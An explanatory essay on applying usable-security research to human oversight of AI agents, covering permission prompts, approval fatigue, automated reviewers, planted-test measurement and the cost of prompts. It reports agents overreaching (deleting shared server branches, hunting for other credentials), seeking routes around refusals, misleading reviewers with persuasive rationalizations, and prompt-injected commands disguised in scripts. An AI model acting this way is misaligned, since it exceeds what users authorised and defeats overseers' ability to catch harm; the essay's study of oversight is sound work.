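# What usable security research teaches about designing human oversight of AI agents

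## What overseers of AI agents are asked to do, and why security research bears on it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands on a computer, sending email, filling in web forms or spending money. Each action is called a tool call. Agents sometimes take harmful or unauthorised actions, so most products give a person the job of noticing and stopping them. This person, the overseer, is usually the one who gave the agent its task. The most familiar means of oversight is the permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs.

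Usable security is the branch of computer security research that studies how people use, misuse and evade protective measures such as passwords, encryption and browser warnings. For more than 25 years, its researchers have studied people who have to make quick, repeated security decisions while busy with other work, as overseers of AI agents now do daily. Much, but not all, of what they learned applies to overseeing agents.

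### A short coding session

Suppose an engineer opens Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company Anthropic, and tells it to fix a failing login test and then clean up old branches. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Engineers keep some branches on their own machines and share others on a server, where colleagues use them. The engineer has chosen Manual mode, in which, according to Anthropic's documentation, the program stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The session might go like this:

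1. The agent reads the test and the login code. Reading these files needs no permission.
2. It requests permission to edit the login code, then to run the tests. The engineer allows both.
3. The tests need a missing software package. The agent requests permission to download it, and the engineer agrees.
4. The agent edits the code again and reruns the tests, with a prompt each time. The engineer allows both, and the test passes.
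5. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out by a pattern the ones that look old, and requests permission to run a command that deletes them.

This last request, the sixth prompt, looks much like the other five, and the engineer is already thinking about the next job. But the engineer meant the branches on the laptop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked for a clean-up of old branches and the agent issued a delete for branches on the server. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user's task authorised. It can happen without an attacker, even when the agent is trying to help.

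Six prompts are few compared with the "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions that prompts require developers to make each day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Forms of oversight in current products

The engineer in the example above approves each action. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement with two layers. A sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy sets when it must ask for approval. Agents that use the web tend to ask based on the consequences of an action. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that aims to ask before it sends a message, submits a form or changes the user's data, and that may hand control back to the user for a payment. OpenAI's *Using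 cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists what users should check before confirming: the website and recipient, the item or date, any change of price, and the proposed action itself.

Plan approval moves the user's decision to the start of the task. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes down what it proposes to do, and in most sessions it cannot edit the code until the engineer accepts. Google's browser agent also shows a plan and waits for the user to start the task. People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its individual permission prompts. Some of that gap must come from ordinary disagreement about how to do the work, so it is weak evidence about safety. In the session above, the user would probably have approved a plan that included "clean up old branches", because the problem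 was in a detail that the agent decided later.

Active watching means following the agent's work as it happens. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a browser agent that pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching. An earlier OpenAI product had a "watch mode" for the same purpose, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Other designs don't require the user to watch. OpenAI's cloud browser can keep working in the background after the user leaves the conversation. It pauses if it needs information or a confirmation, and it stops if a website requires the user to sign in.

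In automated review, other software, often a second AI model, replaces the human overseer for most actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Codex, where a separate agent judges each request to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox, and under manual approval each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval when the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic has been making auto mode the default since August 2026, so many new users of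 Claude Code no longer start out approving each action.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits actions that people can undo. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files in the working folder without asking, and the engineer later reads a diff, a list of the changed lines. If the engineer has saved an earlier version, a bad edit is easy to reverse. But if the agent has already sent an email, reviewing it can't undo that.

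### Usable security and the errors that designers can predict

Sasse's *Designing for the Human Element in Security* traces the demand for usable security to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a cipher system be easy to use and cause no "stress of mind". Sasse starts her history of the modern field with two studies that appeared in 1999. In one, she and Anne Adams found that staff could not cope with the work that password policies created. The other was a test of encryption software.

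*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting email, because its interface was good by the standards of ordinary consumer software. The twelve participants all had experience with email, but none could explain public-key encryption, in which a sender locks a message with the recipient's public key and only the recipient's private key opens it. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. Four succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted while trying to work out the program. Two noticed at once, and the third apparently believed that the program had encrypted the message for him.

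Twelve people is a small sample, and the fractions would surely change in a larger one, but the pattern of errors is more informative. Of the eleven who figured out how to encrypt, seven used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read the result. When most users make the same mistake, blaming each of them explains very little, and a designer could have predicted this one by watching a few people use the program. Whitten and Tygar call the matter "inescapably a user interface design problem". Any design also has to accept what they call the "unmotivated user", who sits down to send email or browse the web and for whom security is at best a secondary goal.

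"Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" defines security software as usable if its users reliably learn which security tasks they need to perform, can work out how to perform them, do not make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. Designers of agents should take the fourth condition seriously. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode with no sandbox, and that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets through almost anything.

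Security designers have made three mistakes often enough that anyone designing oversight should test for them. One is to blame the user. At the telecommunications company BT, security staff blamed the rising number of password resets on a few careless employees who asked for six or more a month. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich examined six months of helpdesk logs in *Transforming the "Weakest Link"* and found that normal users accounted for 91.7% of the resets, so the careless few did not cause most of them. The paper also says that over 90% of users cannot cope with passwords, but this does not follow, because the figure is a share of resets, not of users. Similarly, Google's help page for its browser agent lists real safeguards but also tells users that they are responsible for the agent's actions, including mistakes and unexpected purchases.

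Another mistake is to ask for people's attention too often. Sasse and two colleagues coined the term "compliance budget" for the limited effort that people will put into security demands before they ignore or evade them. The remaining mistake is to give advice that takes more effort than it saves, and the researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2009 that much security advice does this. On its page, Google calls monitoring the most important protection against risk. A user who took that literally and watched every task from start to finish would lose much of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

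### Where a permission prompt can fail

Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) gives designers a checklist for finding such faults before users do. It treats a security message as a communication to a human receiver and lists the points where that communication can fail to produce the right action. The full list also covers the receiver's background and training, but the essentials for a permission prompt are that it arrives and that the person notices, understands and believes it and can act on it. The engineer's sixth prompt can fail at any of these points.

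An overseer may not receive the permission prompt they need. Cranor ranks messages from passive, such as an icon that changes colour, to active, such as a message that blocks the task until the user responds. A permission prompt is about as active as a message can be, but it appears only if no earlier decision has suppressed it. Git, the program that manages the branches, deletes a branch on a server with a variant of its "push" command, so an engineer who once set a standing rule (a decision made in advance about a whole class of actions) to allow every push may never see the request to delete one. Cranor also counts interference by attackers among the problems at the arrival stage. An agent acting on hostile instructions from a web page might wrap a dangerous command in a harmless-looking script, so that the overseer receives a prompt that doesn't reveal the command.

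In Cranor's scheme, noticing a message requires a person to switch attention to it and keep it there long enough to take the message in. A blocking prompt forces the switch but cannot guarantee that attention stays. The engineer has just seen five similar prompts, so habituation, the weakening of attention to something seen repeatedly, may already have begun. Cranor cautions that frequent active warnings about minor hazards may lead people to ignore similar warnings about severe ones. Anthropic's engineers call it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

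To understand the prompt, the engineer has to see that the command acts on the server and know which branches it would remove, even though the command may contain only a pattern and no branch names. Misunderstanding is also more dangerous here than in Cranor's example of browser warnings about phishing sites. Some users in that research mistook the warning for a temporary fault in the website and kept clicking the link in the email, but they came to no harm because the browser kept blocking the page. If the engineer misreads the sixth prompt and clicks "yes", the command will delete the branches.

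Belief covers both trust in the message and the motivation to act on it. The engineer has seen five harmless prompts in a row and can reasonably treat that as evidence that the sixth is harmless too. Offering a choice may also reassure people. One participant in the phishing research reasoned that a warning with an option to proceed could not be about anything very bad.

If the engineer does become suspicious, a good answer depends on whose branches these are and whether copies exist elsewhere. If the prompt offers only "yes" and "no", the engineer has to leave it and run other commands by hand to find out, while the work is paused. Cranor based her framework on an older model from warnings research, and she added the question of capability because people are sometimes blamed for failing at tasks they were never able to do.

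Cranor deliberately leaves the links between the framework's parts vague, and the framework doesn't include how often each failure occurs. It is also part of a larger procedure whose order matters. The designer lists the tasks that depend on a person, tries to automate them, and only then looks for failures in the remaining tasks and tries to fix them. If people still fail too often, the designer returns to automation, and a tool that once seemed too unreliable may turn out to be better than the person.

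### How far the comparison reaches

An engineer who answers prompts in the middle of other work is in much the same position as someone who sees a browser warning. Security is a secondary goal for both, and dismissing the message is the quickest way back to the task. The engineer is worse off in one respect, because nothing has identified the particular action as suspicious. A browser shows a phishing warning when software has found grounds for suspicion, whereas a prompt in Manual mode appears because the action belongs to a broad category, such as commands that change files. Cranor distinguishes warnings, which alert people to a hazard, from notices, which give them facts to judge by. The permission prompt interrupts people as a warning does but gives them a notice to read, so one would expect them to approve it at least as readily as they dismiss browser warnings.

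The closest comparison for people who monitor agents full time is the security operations centre, where analysts watch alerts from an organisation's network throughout a shift. Security is the analysts' main task, so the problem of the unmotivated user mostly doesn't apply to them, but they still face false alarms, large numbers of alerts and boredom. Whitten and Tygar drew a similar distinction in 1999 between users of personal computers and operators of aircraft or factories, whose employers, one hopes, select and train them carefully. Findings about browser warnings apply only partly to teams that monitor agents full time.

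Agents also differ from browsers in that they explain their actions, so an overseer may read a fluent argument for approving a step. Users never faced such an argument for clicking through a browser warning, so older research could not cover its effect. Anthropic's engineers hide the agent's own messages from the model that reviews its actions, because the agent could produce "persuasive rationalizations", for instance that the user had implicitly approved the step earlier. When they gave the reviewing model those messages and the results of tool calls, it did worse on a test set of overreach from real sessions. A human overseer usually reads such messages just before deciding, but the test did not measure whether people resist them better than the model did.

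Another difference is that a browser warning concerns one page, whereas harm from an agent can build up over many steps that each look innocent. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent got a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other credentials it could use. Refusing an agent's action is also less final, because the agent may look for another way to the same goal. That is welcome if the other way is safer, but not if it merely avoids the check.

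The last difference favours the overseer, since other software can check an agent's actions before they run. Cranor gives the precedent of antivirus programs, which used to ask users about every virus they detected but by 2008 often dealt with infected files unaided. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which the agent could mislead its reviewer, and the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. Even so, the check changes what reaches a person. In the Codex snapshot, the reviewer had already refused all three actions that ended in a question to the user. A person who gets such a question knows that the action has been checked and refused, which the engineer at the sixth prompt had no way of knowing.

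## Measuring whether approvals are real checks

A company that wants to know whether its engineers would catch a request like the sixth prompt usually has only one figure, the approval rate, or the share of permission prompts that people allow. In Claude Code it is 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate can't prove it, because a careful overseer who sees almost only safe requests also approves almost everything.

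### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 2 are harmful, and three people each answer all of them.

| Overseer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2 of 2 | 0 of 998 | 99.8% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 2 | 0 of 998 | 100% |
| Fussy about style, blind to danger | 0 of 2 | 30 of 998 | 97.0% |

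The approval rates of the perfect overseer and the one who approves everything differ by 0.2 percentage points. The fussy overseer has the lowest approval rate and would look the most vigilant to a manager tracking that rate, but stopped nothing harmful.

What the manager needs is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions shown to an overseer that the overseer refuses. Call it d. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, and f the share of harmless requests that the overseer refuses. Then:

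refusal rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

When very few prompts are harmful, the overall refusal rate depends almost entirely on how often users refuse harmless ones. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts. Even if 1 prompt in 100 were harmful, which is probably far too high an estimate, that rate could equally come from users who refuse every harmful prompt and 2.02% of harmless ones, or from users who refuse no harmful prompts and 3.03% of harmless ones.

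OpenAI's automated reviewer has both a very high approval rate and a high detection rate. In a sample of the company's internal traffic from March 2026, it approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox. Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so OpenAI tested the reviewer separately on invented ones. It refused 90.3% of the cases of overreach, according to OpenAI figures that the website Claw Times reproduces.

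The approval rate is also less reliable than it looks. Anthropic gave an earlier figure of 93% in March 2026, and mvidmar, who writes the newsletter *The AI Architect*, points out that the company has not explained the difference. The rate doesn't cover people who never see a prompt, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

An organisation can learn more from how long people spend on each request and whether they refuse some kinds more than others. It can learn most by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and measuring how often people catch them.

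### A field study of 25 million browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) is still the best model for this kind of measurement. The study used data that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users to record how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. Its main measure was the clickthrough rate, the share of displayed warnings that people dismiss to continue.

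| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may trick users into giving up passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing rates are easy to interpret because both browsers took their warnings from a list of dangerous sites that contained almost no errors, so nearly every clickthrough was a mistake. People heeded between 77% and 93% of these warnings, which is a respectable detection rate for members of the public in a hurry.

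SSL warnings are harder to interpret, because a browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a badly configured server. Someone who clicks through may be careless or may know that the site is safe. Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate is therefore ambiguous in the same way as Claude Code's 97% approval rate.

Some of the gap between the two browsers' clickthrough rates may also come from how often each repeated a warning. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who comes across two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. This user would see two warnings in Firefox and dismiss one, a clickthrough rate of 50%, but would see ten in Chrome and dismiss nine, a rate of 90%.

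Standing rules can lower an engineer's approval rate without changing how carefully the engineer reviews requests. Say an agent asks 18 times to run the same tests and makes two other requests, one of which the engineer refuses. Without a rule, the engineer approves 19 of 20 prompts, or 95%. If the engineer approves the tests once and saves a rule allowing them, only three prompts appear and the approval rate is 67%. A manager comparing the two rates would wrongly conclude that the engineer had become much more vigilant. Counting each distinct kind of request once per session avoids most of this problem.

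Akhawe and Felt also looked for signs that people were reading the warnings. Chrome's SSL warning gave the reason for the error in its main text, and the clickthrough rate varied with the reason, from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an untrusted issuer. Firefox gave the reason only in a second dialog, where the share of people who went ahead stayed between 78% and 88%. Akhawe and Felt conclude that Firefox users ignored the reasons. The Firefox figures cover only people who had already started to add an exception, which weakens the comparison, but comparing rates across different reasons is still a useful method. If engineers refuse 3% of requests to run tests and 3% of requests to delete things on a shared server, they are probably not distinguishing between the two.

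In a comparison of this type, Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. The gap is weak evidence about safety, but it rules out the idea that people approve whatever Claude proposes.

Decision times are useful mainly for spotting approvals that were too quick to involve any reading. Of the people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left the page did so within 3.5 seconds. People also dismissed the most common type of error fastest. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 40-word permission prompt takes ten seconds to read, so someone who approves an unfamiliar one in 1.5 seconds has not read it. A fast approval is much weaker evidence of carelessness when the prompt is for a test command that the engineer has seen all morning.

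Slow approvals don't prove care either, since the person may have stepped away or may have read the prompt and misjudged it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision and still approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

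Logs can also record whether people look for more information, which they rarely do. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened the technical details. A company's engineers may be no more careful than the public. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suspect that technical skill makes people readier to dismiss warnings, but they inferred that skill from people's choice of software.

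### How laboratory studies can mislead

These clickthrough rates were lower than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. Many of those studies tested warnings that browser makers later replaced, sometimes because of the studies. Akhawe and Felt also attribute the difference to the laboratory setting. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 57 people saw an SSL warning while logging in to a bank's website, and 53% continued. Among those using their own passwords, only 36% did. The rest were playing a role with invented passwords, so continuing didn't put their own accounts at risk.

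In a later laboratory experiment by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox SSL warning. A warning with the same layout had a 33% clickthrough rate in the field. The two warnings were worded differently, which may explain part of the difference, but 46% of participants said afterwards that they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task.

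Laboratory studies can also overstate how well people catch problems. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later judged all 100 scans in one laboratory session and missed 12%. Half the scans in that session showed cancer, compared with about 3 in 1,000 in everyday screening, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The two settings differed in other ways, but it is hard to think of one that would make radiologists less careful with patients they believed were real.

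Experiments on agent oversight can be distorted in both ways, and their results vary widely. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the requests were unsafe, and people with the conventional prompt refused 45% of those. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions one at a time refused about 60% of the overreaching ones. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. The tasks were too different for an average to be meaningful, so an organisation that wants to know its detection rate will have to measure it.

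### Anthropic's experiment with a planted command

Anthropic's experiment, published in August 2026, is closer to everyday oversight because the dangerous request was rare and arrived in the middle of other work. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

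The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's automated review blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the review blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. By subtraction, the testers and the review both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
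| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Applying both checks to every command would have stopped 943 of them (89.6%), 0.6 percentage points more than the software alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the software's, they should have refused about 13.6% of the 116 commands that the software missed, or 16, but they refused 6. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which weakens the case for relying on a person to catch what the software lets through.

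Detection also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The experiment's most serious weakness is that the testers were not protecting anything of their own. Like the participants in the browser studies, they had a task to finish and could assume that the environment was safe. The laboratory seems to have exaggerated how often people ignore Firefox's SSL warning, since the clickthrough rate was 80% in the laboratory and 33% in the field. If this experiment exaggerated neglect by the same ratio, a rough estimate is that the testers' 86.4% approval of dangerous commands would correspond to about 36% in real work. Detection would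 then be about 64%, much higher than in the experiment but still well below the software's 89%.

The design also favoured the testers because they knew someone was judging their work and the commands were clearly dangerous. An agent that deletes the wrong branches while tidying up is harder to catch.

Anthropic also sells the automated alternative, and it published the results to justify making it the default. It did not report how often the testers and the software refused harmless commands, so a reader can't tell how much of the software's advantage comes from better judgement and how much from blocking more readily. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant approval by people, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's related claims about attacks through hostile text.

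The finding that most testers missed an obvious danger is hard to dismiss. The 13.6% figure is much less certain, and it may not apply to engineers working on their own code.

### Running planted tests in an organisation

An organisation can check its documentation to confirm that somebody is responsible for approving an agent's actions, or it can test whether that person notices the bad ones. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects both approaches, and mixtures of them, under the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The paper warns that testing properly takes expertise in running studies with people.

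Airports have the most experience with planted tests. Their X-ray systems project images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer reacts. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at one European airport. Officers who found more of the projected items were also more likely to find real ones that auditors tried to smuggle through. But the projected items were easier to find, so a detection rate from planted tests is likely to overstate somewhat how often overseers catch real problems.

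The steps below use the example of a company with 50 engineers who each answer 60 permission prompts a day, 20 working days a month, or 60,000 prompts a month in total.

1. Decide which harms the tests should cover, and write requests that could plausibly come up in the engineer's current task. A command to erase the whole disk during a login fix is too easy to spot, whereas a command to delete server branches during a clean-up is a fair test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), airport officers judged that 34% of projected images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Staff who learn to spot the fakes are no longer being tested on the danger.

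2. Change only the text of the prompt, as Anthropic did, so that the planted command cannot run whatever the engineer answers. Then show the agent's original request as a new prompt. Airport officers likewise have to inspect the bag again after the projected item disappears, because it might contain a real threat as well.

3. Measure refusals of harmless requests too. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise seem perfect. They combine the two rates into a standard index of sensitivity, d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests refused and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A team that refuses 50% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones scores about 1.64. So does a team that refuses 79% and 20%, which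 means that it is no better at telling the two apart and simply refuses more. Ordinary prompts can supply the harmless cases if a second engineer confirms that they were safe.

4. Keep the tests rare. Four per engineer per month would be 200 tests in 60,000 prompts, or 1 in 300. Frequent tests change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that students searching for rare letters on a screen missed fewer of them when the researchers mixed in extra targets and pointed them out afterwards. The benefit went mainly to letters that resembled the extra ones. This is welcome as training, but a company that always plants the same kind of deletion may end up with engineers who are good at catching only that.

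5. Collect enough tests to answer the question. Two months of testing gives 400 results. If the engineers detect half of the planted commands, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, and with 100 results it would be about 10. These margins assume independent answers, but eight answers from one engineer will tend to resemble each other. It is safer to calculate a rate for each engineer and work out the margin from the spread of those 50 rates. For the combined index, Gan and Gan calculate that 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases give a standard error of about 0.25. That is enough to tell the team that scores 1.64 from one that detects 90% of harmful requests with 5% false alarms, which scores 2.93, but small changes from month to month would be lost in the noise.

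6. Choose the timing at random, with half of the tests early in a session and half late. This avoids the weakness in Anthropic's comparison, because the same engineers then take tests at both points. With 200 results from each, a fall from 17% to 5% would be unmistakable.

7. Don't use the results to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability and not luck. Reaching 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups, took about 100 tests per officer while the images were still challenging. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for the person, took 214 on average. At four tests a month, an engineer would need more than two years to complete 100 and nearly four and a half to complete 214. Speeding this up to 100 tests in a month would make 1 prompt in 12 a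 fake.

8. Tell staff before starting that planted tests will appear, what kinds of harm they cover, that the commands can't run, and who will see the results. Keep the timing secret. The airport's officers knew about the tests, and the radiologists had given written consent, yet none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted scan. When an engineer refuses a planted command, say at once that it was a test, or the engineer may spend the next half hour investigating something that the agent never tried to do. Decide in advance what will happen when someone approves one, as a company should before it sends staff simulated phishing emails.

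## Working out what each request costs and what it is worth

A permission prompt may not be worth showing even if people usually answer it correctly. If the action almost never does harm, the time people spend on the prompt can outweigh the harm they prevent. Security researchers weighed the same tradeoff in advice to computer users long before there were AI agents. Their calculation also applies to permission prompts once the detection rate is added.

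### Herley's case against security advice

Many experts used to explain weak passwords and ignored warnings by saying that users were lazy. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that the users were making a sensible choice. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in effort, usually every day, but only the people who would otherwise have become victims gain anything. Experts tended to approve of any advice that reduced a risk at all. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, set a stricter test:

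cost of following the advice < reduction in risk × harm to a victim

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. That averages 6 minutes per user per year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every case. If it prevents half the cases, the limit is about half a second. A comment on the paper in Communications of the ACM called this a "frighteningly low bar".

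Herley's best-documented case was the advice to spot phishing sites by reading web addresses. The advice grew as attackers adapted. Users first learned to distrust numeric addresses, then to look for misspellings such as "paypa1", and then to read domain names from right to left, because attackers had begun putting the real company's name in the wrong place. Herley put phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year among 180 million online adults. That is 33 cents each, or less than three minutes of work at the minimum wage of the time. He also calculated that if 0.37% of users lost 10 hours each to phishing, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Reading addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long.

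Herley was even harsher about SSL warnings. Phishing sites hardly ever used certificates then, so nearly all the warnings were about legitimate sites with expired or faulty certificates, and he knew of no evidence that a warning had ever saved anyone. This argument is weaker than the one about phishing, because when a warning does turn someone away from an attack, there is no victim to report it. Both arguments are based on the web of 2009 and are a poor guide to today's risks. Herley also accepted that much security advice does some good, and he told users not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore it.

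### A break-even test for a permission prompt

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the action is harmful and the overseer refuses it. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, d the detection rate, H the harm in dollars and c the cost of reviewing the prompt. The prompt pays for itself if:

p × d × H > c

If an engineer's time costs $90 an hour and a prompt takes 8 seconds to review, c is $0.20. Dividing c by p × d gives the smallest harm that would justify asking. The table uses two detection rates, 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment and a more optimistic 50%. The first may well be too low for engineers working on their own code.

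| Chance that the action is harmful | Break-even harm at 13.6% detection | Break-even harm at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $14,700 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,470 | $400 |
| 1 in 100 | $147 | $40 |

This range for p is wide, but it has some basis in OpenAI's snapshot of its own coding agent, in which the automated reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests to act outside the sandbox. If all seven were harmful, p was about 1 in 100. If only one refusal in a hundred stops real harm, p is closer to 1 in 10,000. Both figures leave out any harmful requests the reviewer missed.

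A request to rerun the tests on a laptop will rarely put $14,700 at risk. But if 1 in 100 requests to delete branches on a shared server during a clean-up is a mistake, the prompt is worth its cost when a mistake would cost more than $147, which is less than the cost of two hours of one engineer's time.

Whether an action can be undone matters as much as what kind of action it is. If a backup exists and restoring the branches takes ten minutes, H falls to $15 and the prompt costs more than it saves at every rate in the table. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests prompts should show how recoverable an action is, so people don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky.

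*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for AI systems that decide when to hand a decision to a person. The system should hand it over when doing so costs less than the chance of an error times the cost of the error. The rule assumes that the person always gets it right. With d at 100%, the break-even harm for a 1-in-10,000 risk would be $2,000, less than a seventh of the figure at 13.6%. A designer who leaves out the detection rate will therefore show people far too many prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's position that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. That covers H and p, but a risky action can still make a poor prompt if people can't tell from the text that it is risky.

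### Wrongful refusals and lost attention

Review time is only part of the cost. Overseers also refuse harmless actions, and then the agent has to find another route or the engineer has to explain what was wrong. If f is the share of harmless requests refused and W is the cost of each such refusal, the test becomes:

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × W

Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts, and almost all of the refused actions must be harmless. If each refusal wastes five minutes, or $7.50, refusals add $0.22 to the cost of the average prompt, more than the time spent reading it costs. The break-even harm for a 1-in-10,000 risk at 13.6% detection then rises from $14,700 to about $31,200. This estimate is probably too high, because engineers often refuse a harmless action to get the work done a better way, which isn't a waste. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against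 AI Agent Overreach?* provides a little direct evidence. In its first 94 usable submissions, agents completed 3.8 percentage points fewer of the required actions when people approved each one than when they relied on rules written in advance, though the margin of error extended down to zero.

Each prompt also leaves users with less attention for later ones. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, treated users' attention as a scarce resource that many parties draw on, and wanted designers to ration it. Herley made the same point using the example of villagers who overgraze a common pasture. When a team adds a prompt for its own feature, it gets whatever protection the prompt offers, but users scrutinize everyone else's prompts slightly less.

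Anthropic's experiment, in which detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, allows a rough estimate of how much each prompt reduces detection at later ones. If the fall is steady and the prompts themselves cause it, each prompt lowers the detection rate for every later prompt by 0.24 percentage points. The first prompt in a session, with 50 still to come, has a 17% chance of catching a harmful action, but it lowers detection across the later prompts by a total of 12 points. If all the actions are equally risky, its net contribution is 5 points. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, this raises its break-even harm from about $11,800 to $40,000.

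The result is worse for prompts about unusually safe actions. If the first action is ten times less likely to be harmful than the later ones, its prompt adds the equivalent of 1.7 points and still takes away 12. It would make the session less safe even if the engineer's time had no value, so no value of H could justify it. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because Anthropic compared different people early and late in their sessions, but if prompts tire people at all, some prompts make the session less safe.

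### What an average can hide

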